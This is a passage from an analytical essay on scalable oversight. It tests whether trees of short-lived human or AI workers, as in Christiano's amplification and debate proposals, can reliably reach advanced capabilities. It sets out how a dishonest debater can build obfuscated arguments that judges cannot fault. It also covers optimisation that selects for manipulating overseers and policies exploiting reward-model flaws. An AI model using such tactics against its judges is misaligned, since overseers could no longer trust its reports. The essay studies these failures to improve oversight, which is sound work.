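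Some other models failed, and this one was brittle. Schuurmans could not get it to follow "if-then-else" instructions reliably, so he rewrote them as simpler "if-then" instructions. Small conventional programs moved text between the model and the memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) regards these programs as a weakness of the earlier proof, because they do some of the computation.

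Their version does not use them. The model reads two symbols from the front of a long string and adds its output to the end. The reading window then moves forward one symbol. With a single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal system of this kind.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the number of rules to 1,857 and found a prompt with which a Llama 4 model executed every one. They then did the same with networks whose weights were still random. For each network, they trained a code that translated the system's symbols into inputs to which the network responded correctly. Every type of network they tried succeeded above a certain size. The code arguably contributed to this success, since it was trained using the right answers to all the rules. Even so, a component with no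 knowledge of the world can evidently do a worker's part in a universal computation. The researchers conclude that training makes this ability easier to use through ordinary language but does not create it.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often overstate such results. Many proofs about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, let the model's reading window or numerical precision grow with the input. Those proofs describe a series of ever larger models, but a model in use has a fixed window. What it can compute then depends heavily on how the surrounding system handles text that no longer fits. If the system replaces old text with a summary, the model has only a constant amount of memory, however long the input. If it adds each new symbol to the end and moves the window forward, the memory is proportional to the length of the input. More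 sophisticated methods can give full universality. A system that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it contains, so its universality is not evidence about the model.

In the construction by Lewandowski and colleagues, universality depends on 14 of the 1,857 rules. Every step removes one symbol from the front of the string. Most rules also add one to the end, which keeps the string the same length, but those 14 add two, which lets it grow.

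The same limits apply to people who work in relays. Suppose each worker leaves a one-page summary for the next and then stops. However many workers take part, the relay cannot keep track of more than one page of information, so it could not compile an index to a large library. Zhu's argument that a chain of workers can emulate one person thinking for a long time therefore holds only if the notes can grow and short-lived workers can find the part they need.

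### Why passing this check settles little

A random neural network can meet this standard, and so could a well-trained animal in principle. Chimps can presumably match a symbol to a rule, but Christiano places them below his threshold, so the threshold must require more than that. Zhu defines a universal reasoner only in terms of Turing machines and doesn't specify the extra requirement.

The amount of work required can also be impossibly large. Zhu suggests that workers could play Go by exhaustive search, but there are about 3 × 10²⁵ ways to play even the first ten moves. If every person alive examined one of these sequences every ten minutes without a break, they would need nearly 80 billion years, and a full game usually lasts for more than 200 moves. AlphaGo's network lets it play superbly while searching only a small fraction of the possibilities. A proof that exhaustive search would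 work is no evidence that workers could find such a shortcut.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a similar tree, which ends in questions to people, as needing too many resources to run in full. The institute's researchers hope to skip most of the steps by using debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work established which problems debate can solve in principle, but not how much of the debate the judge must inspect. They propose to measure this as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide correctly.

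A bigger omission is that the proofs take the program as given. Every problem in EXP has a machine that solves it, and Hubinger assumes that the workers know that machine's rules. Someone who wants a better battery has no such machine to start from. The workers could try every program in order of length, but they would need a way to recognise a good battery design. There are also 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs of just 100 bits. For language models, universality guarantees that a prompt exists for any computable behaviour, but Lewandowski and colleagues concede that finding it may be very hard. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) addresses a related gap, between what transformers can represent and what they learn, by training a small transformer to execute programs step by step instead of assuming that it could.

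### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

Even if someone supplied a program efficient enough to run, the workers might run it without understanding it. This is a central objection in Yudkowsky's critique for MIRI. He had asked Christiano what a large collection of small, aligned agents would look like in practice, before distillation compressed it into one system. As Yudkowsky recalls, Christiano described people who live for a single day and route work between the phone numbers of other agents, with nobody understanding the overall picture.

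Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible answers in Chinese. Yudkowsky accepts that the whole room could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. But then the person has no say in what the room does, so if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the order will not reflect what the person likes to eat.

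Yudkowsky makes the same point about an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. With enough time and tape, the dog could run a program that does advanced mathematics such as Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks, but the dog would understand none of the mathematics. Its good nature would have no effect on what the program did. Replacing the dog with kind and conscientious people would not help much. Yudkowsky imagines letting them write a different symbol whenever they have a moral objection, but if they can't tell whether the program is doing good or harm, they don't know when to object.

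The science-fiction writer Greg Egan takes a more hopeful view of universality. He compares people to his 1988 Amiga computer, which could in principle do almost anything his 2008 iMac could, if he had the patience to keep swapping disks. He suspects that people with enough patience and a very large notebook could come to grips with anything a far more advanced alien knew. But a person might use the notebook either to work through the alien's ideas until they made sense, or to spend a billion years simulating the alien's brain. In the second case only the simulation would understand the ideas, and the person would be in the same position as the dog.

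Christiano's reply concerns alignment more than understanding. He has never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning processes that select strongly for some outcome. He wants to start with weak agents that are free of problematic optimisation, combine them into a more capable system without introducing any, and then repeat the process.

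Yudkowsky gives an example of how the second step could go wrong. A large enough collection of workers might end up running something like a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly generates many candidate answers, then keeps and varies those the workers approve of most. Even if every worker were honest, the process would favour answers that manipulate them. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. He thinks their real disagreement is about whether cognitive work can be decomposed without such optimisation.

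The reply seems sound, but it means Christiano can't rely on the Turing-machine argument. Trying out programs until one scores well is a powerful selection process, and so is training a network whose calculations the workers then perform by hand. If amplification has to avoid such methods, the workers' ability to execute any program no longer supports the claim that they can safely reach any capability. Christiano needs the stronger claim that they can do so by decomposing questions in ways they understand.

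### Reasoning the workers can vouch for

Understanding must be possible without any single worker grasping the whole problem, or no large tree would qualify. Large engineering projects already work this way. An engineer who approves a bridge relies on other people's tests of the steel, but knows what the tests measure and why the results matter to whether the bridge will stand. Similarly, a worker can vouch for its reasoning if it can explain why correct answers to its subquestions would answer its own question. If every worker can do this, some worker can explain each step from the smallest subquestions to the top-level question.

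Workers can follow mechanical steps and still meet this standard. Long division follows rules as rigid as a Turing machine's, but the worker who requested it may know exactly why the method gives the right result. If the workers were instead multiplying the weights of a neural network that designs bridges, any of them could check that each multiplication was correct, but nobody could explain why the final number shows that the bridge is safe. The chain breaks at the top, where someone accepted the program's output as an answer to the original question.

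*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* formally models something close to this idea. It represents an AI system's work as a computation whose every step people can judge. If people can correctly assess the computation this way, a suitable debate between two AI systems needs only a fixed number of human judgements. The model captures vouching only if people judge the reasons for a conclusion. If they judge only whether each step followed a rule, a Turing machine that nobody understands would pass.

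The disputed threshold is therefore the level of competence at which workers can reach any capability through reasoning they can vouch for. An overseer passes the purely computational check if it can apply every rule of a small universal machine and the set-up gives its workers memory that can grow. A person with ten minutes has enough time to apply one rule. Failure would show up as wrong entries in the table of rules, or as a tree that solves problems until the information it has to keep no longer fits in its notes, after which adding workers doesn't help.

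An experimenter could test whether the workers are also reasoning by giving them a program that uses a plausible but mistaken method, such as estimating a bridge's strength from the average strength of its beams instead of the strength of the weakest one. Workers who only execute the program will return its answer without objecting. If they can vouch for their reasoning, at least one of them should notice that the average does not determine the bridge's strength.

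## Whether errors shrink or grow as the tree gets larger

People and language models make mistakes, and a large tree gives them many chances to do so. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each done by a different worker, and a single mistake spoils the result. If each worker is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the tree succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the probability falls to about 0.004%.

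Repeating each step makes errors much rarer. If three workers do the step separately and the tree takes the majority answer, the step goes wrong only when at least two of them are wrong. This happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, so the tree now completes 1,000 steps correctly 74% of the time.

| Workers per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
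| 1 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 3 | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

These figures assume that somebody counts the votes perfectly, but in a consultation tree another fallible worker counts them. They also assume that workers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they are all copies of the same person.

### Noisy gates

Mathematicians have solved the vote-counting problem for simple electronic components called gates. A gate takes a few bits, each 0 or 1, and outputs one bit. A noisy gate gives the wrong output with some fixed probability ε. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), the fact that animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts led John von Neumann to guess that noisy gates could compute reliably. In 1956 he showed that they can, with extra layers of gates,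 if ε is below a critical level.

That level is easy to derive for a tree of three-way majority gates. Suppose each of a gate's three inputs is wrong with probability x, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong with probability 3x²(1 − x) + x³, which simplifies to 3x² − 2x³. The gate itself can turn a right majority into a wrong output or a wrong majority into a right one, so its output is wrong with probability

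x′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³).

The next layer starts from x′, and so on. An error rate of one half, which is no better than a coin toss, always reproduces itself. What matters is whether a slightly lower error rate moves away from one half or back towards it. Writing x = ½ − d, where d is the tree's advantage over a coin toss, turns the formula into

d′ = (1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³).

When d is small, the cubed term hardly matters, so each layer multiplies the advantage by about 1.5(1 − 2ε). This factor is more than 1 if ε is below 1/6, so a small advantage grows with each layer until it reaches a stable level. If ε is above 1/6, the factor is less than 1, and the advantage shrinks with each layer and eventually disappears.

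The table shows both cases, starting from inputs that are wrong 30% of the time.

| Layers of voting | Error when ε = 5% | Error when ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 35.3% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 37.1% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 44.3% |
| no limit | 5.9% | 50.0% |

Even in the good case, the error never falls below 5%, because the last gate can always fail. Someone outside the tree can reduce the error from 5.9% to about 1% by running three separate trees and taking the majority answer.

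The calculation shows only whether a tree can preserve one bit. To compute, a tree also has to combine different bits, which tends to raise the error again. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes the standard construction, which therefore alternates between computing and correcting. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that 1/6 is the exact threshold for trees of three-input gates.

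The threshold depends on how many inputs each gate has. William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1998 that one common type of two-input gate can compute anything if its error rate is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) proved that no tree of two-input gates can tolerate more noise. It also gives a formula, due to Evans and Leonard Schulman, for the threshold with any odd number of inputs. By that formula, five-input gates can tolerate error rates up to 23%, and seven-input gates up to 27%.

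When the error rate is above the threshold, making the tree larger does not overcome the errors. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) proves this for trees that mix two kinds of gate. If one kind fails more than a sixth of the time and the other is at all noisy, the tree can keep a fixed advantage over guessing only on problems that depend on a limited number of inputs, and a larger tree does not raise that limit.

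### How far workers resemble gates

The noisy-gate theorems are about circuits. The comparison with consultation trees is not part of that work and has not been proved, but it is useful because the theorems show that reliable computation is possible when the gates' error rate is below a sharp threshold and impossible when it is above.

A majority gate corresponds to a worker who reads three colleagues' answers and reports the most common one. Most people can do this correctly far more than five times in six when the answers are dates or numbers. Whether they can is much less certain when the answers are long technical arguments and they have ten minutes. The same person could therefore be above that rate for some kinds of question and below it for others.

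Workers have some advantages over gates. A gate that receives two wrong bits can't detect the error, but a worker who is told that a bridge weighs 40 grams may notice the mistake and ask again. Wrong answers to open questions also tend to differ from one another. If two of five workers correctly date an event to 1912 and the others say 1911, 1913 and 1921, the right answer wins with two votes. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) finds the same effect in gates with more than two possible outputs, which can correct more noise because the right value doesn't need a strict majority.

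But right answers can differ too. Three good plans for a research project may have nothing in common, and then there is no majority to report. A more serious difference is that a noisy gate fails at random regardless of its input, while a person is more likely to fail on a hard or misleading question, so asking the same person again may not help.

### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano saw early on that capability amplification would make a system less reliable. If a tree's answer depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% chance of being bad, the answer has nearly a 10% chance of being bad. Several rounds of amplification could make failure almost certain, even if the initial failure rate was very low. He therefore proposed a companion step called reliability amplification, which turns a policy that usually behaves well into one that behaves well more often.

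In the procedure, three copies of the policy discuss the question and each propose an action. Each copy then votes for all the proposals it finds acceptable, and the procedure chooses at random among those with the most votes. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, two or more are bad only 0.03% of the time. When only one is bad, the procedure helps if the two good copies can recognise a good proposal more often than chance.

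This is harder than counting bits, and Christiano says it would be impossible without further assumptions. He imagines a policy that picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't agree on any of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the failure rate stays at 1%. The copies therefore have to be able to reach a consensus. For a series of decisions, they also need a shared plan, so the others can carry on if the copy that thought of it fails.

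The copies must also be roughly equal in ability. One malicious superintelligence could probably outmanoeuvre two well-meaning people in a discussion, even if they had more votes. The discussion also takes time that each copy could have spent on the question, so reliability amplification reduces capability somewhat. This is a particular problem for workers with short lifetimes.

Whether capability amplification and majority voting together reduce errors depends on how reliable the policy is at the start. Suppose, for illustration, that a round of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten and a perfect three-way vote then reduces it. If the policy starts with a failure rate of 0.1%, the rate rises to 1% and then falls to 0.03%, so the policy ends the round more reliable. If it starts at 1%, the rate rises to 10% and falls only to 2.8%, and the next round makes it worse. The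 break-even starting rate is about 0.34%.

Christiano gives a more general condition, which is that over repeated rounds, the capability gained must outweigh the capability lost, and the combined effect on reliability must still be positive. He considers this quite plausible but not certain. He thinks cascading failures could be fatal to the whole approach if reliability amplification works poorly.

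### Mistakes that every copy makes

Voting removes only the mistakes that workers don't share. Christiano's example is an argument clever enough to persuade him to sabotage the group's work. If ten copies of him read the same argument, all ten would sabotage the work. A misleading diagram in an ordinary question could have a similar effect on less important decisions, even if nobody designed it as an attack.

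Suppose that in the opening example, one step in a thousand misleads every worker, and workers otherwise still make independent mistakes 1% of the time. The chance that none of the 1,000 steps is misleading is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and voting cannot raise the tree's success rate above that.

| Workers per step | Success over 1,000 steps, independent errors only | Success with a shared error of 0.1% |
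|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 36% |
| no limit | 100% | 37% |

The shared error is easy to overlook when testing workers individually, because it raises their error rate only from 1% to 1.1%. It is much easier to see when two workers answer the same questions separately. If they made independent mistakes at that rate, both would fail on about one question in 10,000, but with the shared error both fail on about 11 in 10,000.

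Majority voting increases errors on questions that workers usually get wrong. If a question has two possible answers and each worker has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong one, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time. A larger group will be wrong even more often.

Machine learning researchers have run into the same problem when combining reward models, which are trained to predict which outputs people will prefer. A system in training can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws, producing outputs that score well but aren't good. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduces this exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. Some exploits worked on every model in the group because the models all made similar errors.

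Copies of one person would presumably share even more mistakes, since they have the same education and blind spots. Rewording a question for each copy, or having them split it up in different ways, might make their mistakes less alike. But rewording is unlikely to help if the overseer doesn't understand the subject.

### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most impressive demonstration of voting so far. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, the leading language models of the time could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but almost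 never with many more.

Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because the model's reasoning was more likely to have gone wrong in them. The system completed all the moves without an error.

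Voting for a lead of k has a convenient mathematical property. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The lead needed for a given chance of overall success therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If a model is wrong one time in a thousand, a 95% chance of a perfect result requires a lead of two votes for a thousand steps, three for a million and four for a billion. The total number of model calls for s steps grows in proportion to s ln s, only slightly faster than the length of the task. The 20-disk run used just over three million calls, not counting the discarded answers.

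All this works only if p is above one half. Below that, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The steps must also be small. A worker who does a thousand steps in a row, each with a 1% chance of error, almost never gets them all right, so few of the finished copies put to a vote would be correct. By the researchers' formula, giving each worker a thousand steps instead of one would make a million-step task more than 10,000 times as expensive.

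The model's errors were not completely independent. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both of two runs. But in the full experiment, with suspicious answers included, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Discarding long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double failures.

One step needed 18 votes. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but in some answers the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead. The two wrong answers the paper prints give the same illegal move but different resulting positions. Votes counted together only if both the move and the position matched, so these two were counted separately. If the model had made the mistake more consistently, the wrong answer would have had more votes against the correct one.

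The researchers supplied the decomposition. Their strategy alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Each call was therefore much like a worker applying one rule of a Turing machine. The experiment shows that voting can control errors in a very long computation of that kind, but it doesn't show that workers could have found the strategy themselves.

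Meyerson and colleagues draw the same distinction between execution and insight. In a preliminary experiment, they had the model both split multiplication problems into parts and solve the parts, using votes for both tasks. With enough votes, the system solved every problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This task is closer to what a consultation tree has to do, though multiplication has one right answer that anyone can check.

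### Flaws that no worker can find

A tree can also fail when every worker is careful and honest about what they don't know. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing debate, mostly on physics problems, with people in place of the two AI systems. They found that the debater defending a wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew had to contain a flaw, although neither could find it. They called this an obfuscated argument.

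They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. Mathematicians know that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has no factors can pick a number X and say that there are none below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent can't say which. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range into smaller parts, each of which very probably contains no factor.

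Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would fool a judge, since finding factors is well known to be hard. They have a more general recipe. To defend a false claim F, one chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second holds trivially. So exactly one of the two is false, but anyone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. Each claim can then be split in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

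A worker given one of these claims can reasonably rate it 99.9% likely to be true. Ten more workers would reasonably give the same answer, so there would be no mistake for voting to correct. The worker who combines the answers might get the same 1,024 estimates for a sound argument on a difficult subject, so the estimates don't show whether the conclusion is true or false.

In a comment on the post, Barnes applies this to amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the workers don't know how to answer. Without examining every part of both trees, one can't always distinguish a tree that used such a decomposition and got the wrong answer from one that used a good decomposition and got the right answer.

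Even honest workers might produce such arguments, because the kind of selection Yudkowsky warned about could favour these arguments without anyone intending it. Mathematicians have also accepted some false proofs for years, although nobody was trying to deceive them.

Workers also cannot reject every long, delicate argument, because honest arguments are often long and delicate too. An expert may answer a physics question quickly from experience but need many steps to justify the answer to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano give two partly expanded honest arguments that already have around 30 steps each. To side with the honest debater on the smallest steps, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, a requirement they consider probably unreasonable.

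They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check thoroughly, or if it would take many flaws to overturn it. If only one of the 1,024 claims is false, someone who checks 100 at random has about a 10% chance of finding it. But if the conclusion could be wrong only when at least a tenth of the claims were false, 30 random checks of an argument with a wrong conclusion would find a false claim about 96% of the time.

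This challenges the threshold claim more seriously than ordinary mistakes do. Zhu's argument for universality assumes that every difficult insight comes from a chain of easier ones. Even if that is true, the tree may be unable to distinguish the right chain from a wrong one that looks just as good at every step.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible answer by changing the rules so that the sceptical side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover may say that one of these estimates is too high or too low, and then chooses a subclaim to split in the next round. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. The prover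 gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it is wrong.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one, it will probably be true, and the estimate will be only ten percentage points too low. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation. A prover that knows the answers can do much better by challenging the least accurate estimate.

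The researchers prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it has a suitable way to split up the question. They also prove that against a dishonest prover, some estimator strategy wins on average with only moderately more computation than the prover uses, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated.

A suitable decomposition has to be stable, which means that small errors about the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability e of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong with probability at most ρe, where ρ measures how delicate the argument is. If there are five true subclaims and all of them must hold, ρ is 5. If any three of the five are enough, ρ is only 5/3. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, five rounds require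 about 3,000 debates when all five subclaims must hold and about 13 when any three are enough.

The other assumptions are also demanding. For almost all questions, the honest prover must know the answer to every subquestion that might come up. Each round must have few subclaims, because the estimator's work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds on average over many questions, so individual judgements can still be wrong. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the correct answers and can't be run in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds a similar estimator.

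If a correct argument is delicate, the estimator can defeat it by giving many of its steps a low probability. Rejecting such arguments is reasonable for safety, since people can't distinguish them from false ones. But it limits capability, and could impose the kind of ceiling that the threshold claim rules out. Most mathematical proofs depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software to check such proofs mechanically and using debate for questions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions fit either description.

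The original definition of stability led to an error in the main theorem, which three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed. The revised version, dated July 2026, reports no experiments and lists training language models with these rules as future work.

### What it takes to pass

An overseer passes this check if the tree's error rate stays low as tasks get longer, with a practical number of workers on each step. For random mistakes, this requires workers who are right more often than not on every kind of step and can reliably compare their colleagues' answers. If more votes improve the results and longer tasks need only slightly more votes, as in the Hanoi experiment, voting is controlling random mistakes.

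Shared mistakes have to be much rarer. For a 90% chance of success over 1,000 steps, the whole group can fail on no more than about one step in 10,000. To be reasonably confident of a rate that low, an experimenter would need to test about 30,000 questions and find none that every worker gets wrong. With five people spending fifteen minutes on each question, this would take 37,500 person-hours, so the test is much more practical with language models. If the overseer fails the test, the tree's success rate will level off as more workers vote, and the remaining failures will cluster on the same questions.

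To test for obfuscated arguments, the experimenter could give the tree pairs of long arguments about questions with known answers, one sound and the other built by the recipe above. The workers should not know the answers, and the arguments should be too long to check in full. An overseer passes if the tree accepts most of the sound arguments and rejects most of the obfuscated ones. A tree that is equally confident in both fails, even if each of its workers gave a sensible answer.

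## Whether people who live one day can reach ideas that take years to learn

Voting can make workers more reliable, but it can't give them an idea that none of them has had time to understand. People who understand general relativity usually spent years learning the mathematics first. If every worker starts without that mathematics and lives for one day, it isn't obvious how any number of them could come to understand the theory, and whether they could is the central dispute about the threshold.

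### Two hard cases

Christiano describes a task he finds hard himself: writing a very good textbook about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. The workers are copies of someone who lives for a day and has never encountered calculus. In the most natural approaches, at least one worker comes to understand the theory and then explains it. But it may be impossible to teach this person the theory in a day. The workers would then have to write the book without any one of them understanding its subject. The understanding would be spread across many workers, who would somehow have to produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly.

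Yudkowsky's example, in his critique for MIRI, is about inventing something instead of explaining it. His workers also live for one day. They are clever but start out knowing only arithmetic, and by evening they can understand algebra. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation without blindly running a program that does the thinking for them. This method trains a neural network using both how its error changes as its settings change and how that rate of change itself changes. For a network with a million settings, the full table of these second-order changes (the Hessian) would have a trillion entries, so the method calculates only their combined effect in the directions it needs.

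Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because it has no obvious everyday comparison. People can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but he knows of no metaphor that explains Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to use it in a design without understanding calculus mathematically. Even if one exists, he thinks a person who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. Nobody in the tree already knows the subject, so nobody can look for shortcuts on the others' behalf, as a teacher can for a student.

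He has even stronger doubts about less able workers. As he understands the proposal, a realistic version would use workers who are less intelligent than the average person. He isn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

The wheel seems the weakest of these examples, because people can improve technology without understanding it. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, a study of simulated route-finding, cites research in which people made a wheel go faster over several generations without learning the physics. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, reports that selectively copying successful solutions can be enough for such improvement. But these people already had a wheel and could measure its speed,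 while workers have no such simple measure for a sentence about relativity. Christiano also has to be careful with this kind of selection, which keeps whatever scores best.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a copy of the same exchange, Christiano calls all the difficulties legitimate and largely agrees with Yudkowsky's account of them. He still thinks amplification can do things that seem to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimisation. He didn't plan to test that example directly because he considered inventing new algorithms far beyond the machine learning of the time.

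His claim that people with little time converge to good enough answers doesn't explain how workers get past an idea that none of them has time to learn, and neither does his hope of decomposing their thinking. Christiano is more cautious in his essay, where he writes that the most interesting obstruction involves concepts slightly too complicated for any one copy to understand, and that the usual approaches to collaboration mostly don't address this problem.

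### Spreading an idea over many workers

Parts of a relativity textbook would be easy to divide among workers. For example, a clock on the ground runs slower than one far out in space, and the hardest operation in the formula for the difference is a square root. A worker who knows arithmetic can plug in the Earth's mass and radius and find that the clock on the ground loses about 0.02 seconds a year.

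Checking where the formula comes from requires calculus, but perhaps not much understanding of it. A worker can apply the rule that the derivative of x² is 2x without knowing what a derivative is. Christiano mentions mathematical proof as a technique that turns hard problems into long sequences of simple steps, and he hopes there are more general ideas of this kind.

Judging an explanation is harder. Popular accounts often compare curved spacetime to a rubber sheet that sags under a heavy ball, so that marbles roll towards the ball. The marbles roll only because ordinary gravity pulls them down the slope, so the comparison relies on what it is supposed to explain. A careful worker might notice this without knowing any relativity. But the sheet also leaves out the distortion of time, which accounts for almost all the gravity people notice in daily life. A worker can spot that flaw only by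 comparing the picture with the theory. Someone who has seen only the picture may find it convincing, and someone who has only checked a line of algebra has no reason to think about the picture.

Zhu's suggested remedy is the shared memory of strong HCH, which could hold every definition and derivation in the subject. But a worker would still have to keep in mind simultaneously everything they need to compare for the next step.

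Experts treat a familiar concept as a single idea, whereas a beginner has to go back to its definition, and then to the definitions of the words in it. Suppose every definition uses three simpler concepts, and a sentence contains three concepts that are five layers above what the worker knows. Written out in familiar terms, the sentence contains 3 × 3⁵, or 729, concepts. The worker can read all of them in a day but may not understand the sentence as a whole.

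Reaching ideas that take years to learn depends on practice. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that people can't visualise four-dimensional objects but can find ways to represent them and predict their properties, and that this gets easier with practice. Spacetime in relativity is four-dimensional, and a worker who lives for one day hardly has time to practise working with it.

But workers don't always need to open a definition. If they know that a quantity can never be negative, they may be able to rule out an answer without knowing what the quantity represents. An idea can probably be spread over many workers if each step depends on only a few facts like this. It is much less clear whether the steps that lead to new ideas depend on so few facts.

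Christiano suggests studying a closely related problem, how a group can quickly evaluate experts' arguments. He thinks this is probably only superficially easier than solving problems from scratch, since people who can evaluate arguments together will find it much easier to create them together. It would also be a more practical experiment, because a physicist could supply the arguments about relativity and the workers would only have to judge them.

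### A ladder of ability

Zhu's calculation about Fermat's last theorem, mentioned earlier, takes the opposite approach and trades ability for time. The table lists its four steps.

| IQ | Time needed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2,000 years | people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics |
| 160 | 200,000 years | 100 years of work equals one year at IQ 180 |
| 140 | 20 million years | 100 years of work equals one year at IQ 160 |
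| 120 | 2 billion years | 100 years of work equals one year at IQ 140 |

The first line of argument has some historical support, but mathematicians worked in large numbers, taught each other and followed different ideas. One person thinking alone for 2,000 years might follow a single bad idea for most of that time. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, worked on it for about seven years, but he also had years of training and could use theories that other people had developed.

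The history of mathematics gives some reason to think relays can work, since mathematicians have built on the writings of their dead predecessors for 2,000 years. But each mathematician had decades, not one day, to learn from that work and add to it.

Zhu gives no evidence for the other three lines. The exact exchange rate matters little, since a factor of 1,000 would give two trillion years, which is finite. The argument fails only if some step has no finite exchange rate. Hall thinks at least some of the difference in IQ between people is a difference in speed, which extra time would cancel out. But he also writes that people like Newton and Einstein are generally thought to have seen things that ordinary people couldn't, no matter how long they took. If this is true, no amount of extra time will get past that step of the ladder.

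Researchers could test this on a small scale, though nobody can watch a person think for 20 million years. They could find problems that very able people solve in an hour and give less able people 100 hours for each. If the less able group solved nearly all of them, it would seem plausible that 100 hours of their work can replace one hour of the very able group's on problems of that size. If nobody in the less able group solved some of the problems, and most of the very able group solved those easily, the groups would probably differ in more than speed.

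The ladder also assumes one continuous thinker. Two billion years is about 700 billion days, so a relay of one-day workers would need about that many people even if handing over took no time. A single person thinking for two billion years would presumably forget most of what they had done and rely on notes too, but they could spend ten years learning to understand those notes, which a one-day worker can't do.

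If each worker has eight useful hours and spends r of them catching up, the relay needs 8/(8 − r) times as many workers as it would if catching up took no time.

| Hours spent catching up | Workers needed, compared with no catching up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times as many |
| 4 | 2 times |
| 7 | 8 times |
| 7.9 | 80 times |
| 8 or more | no number is enough |

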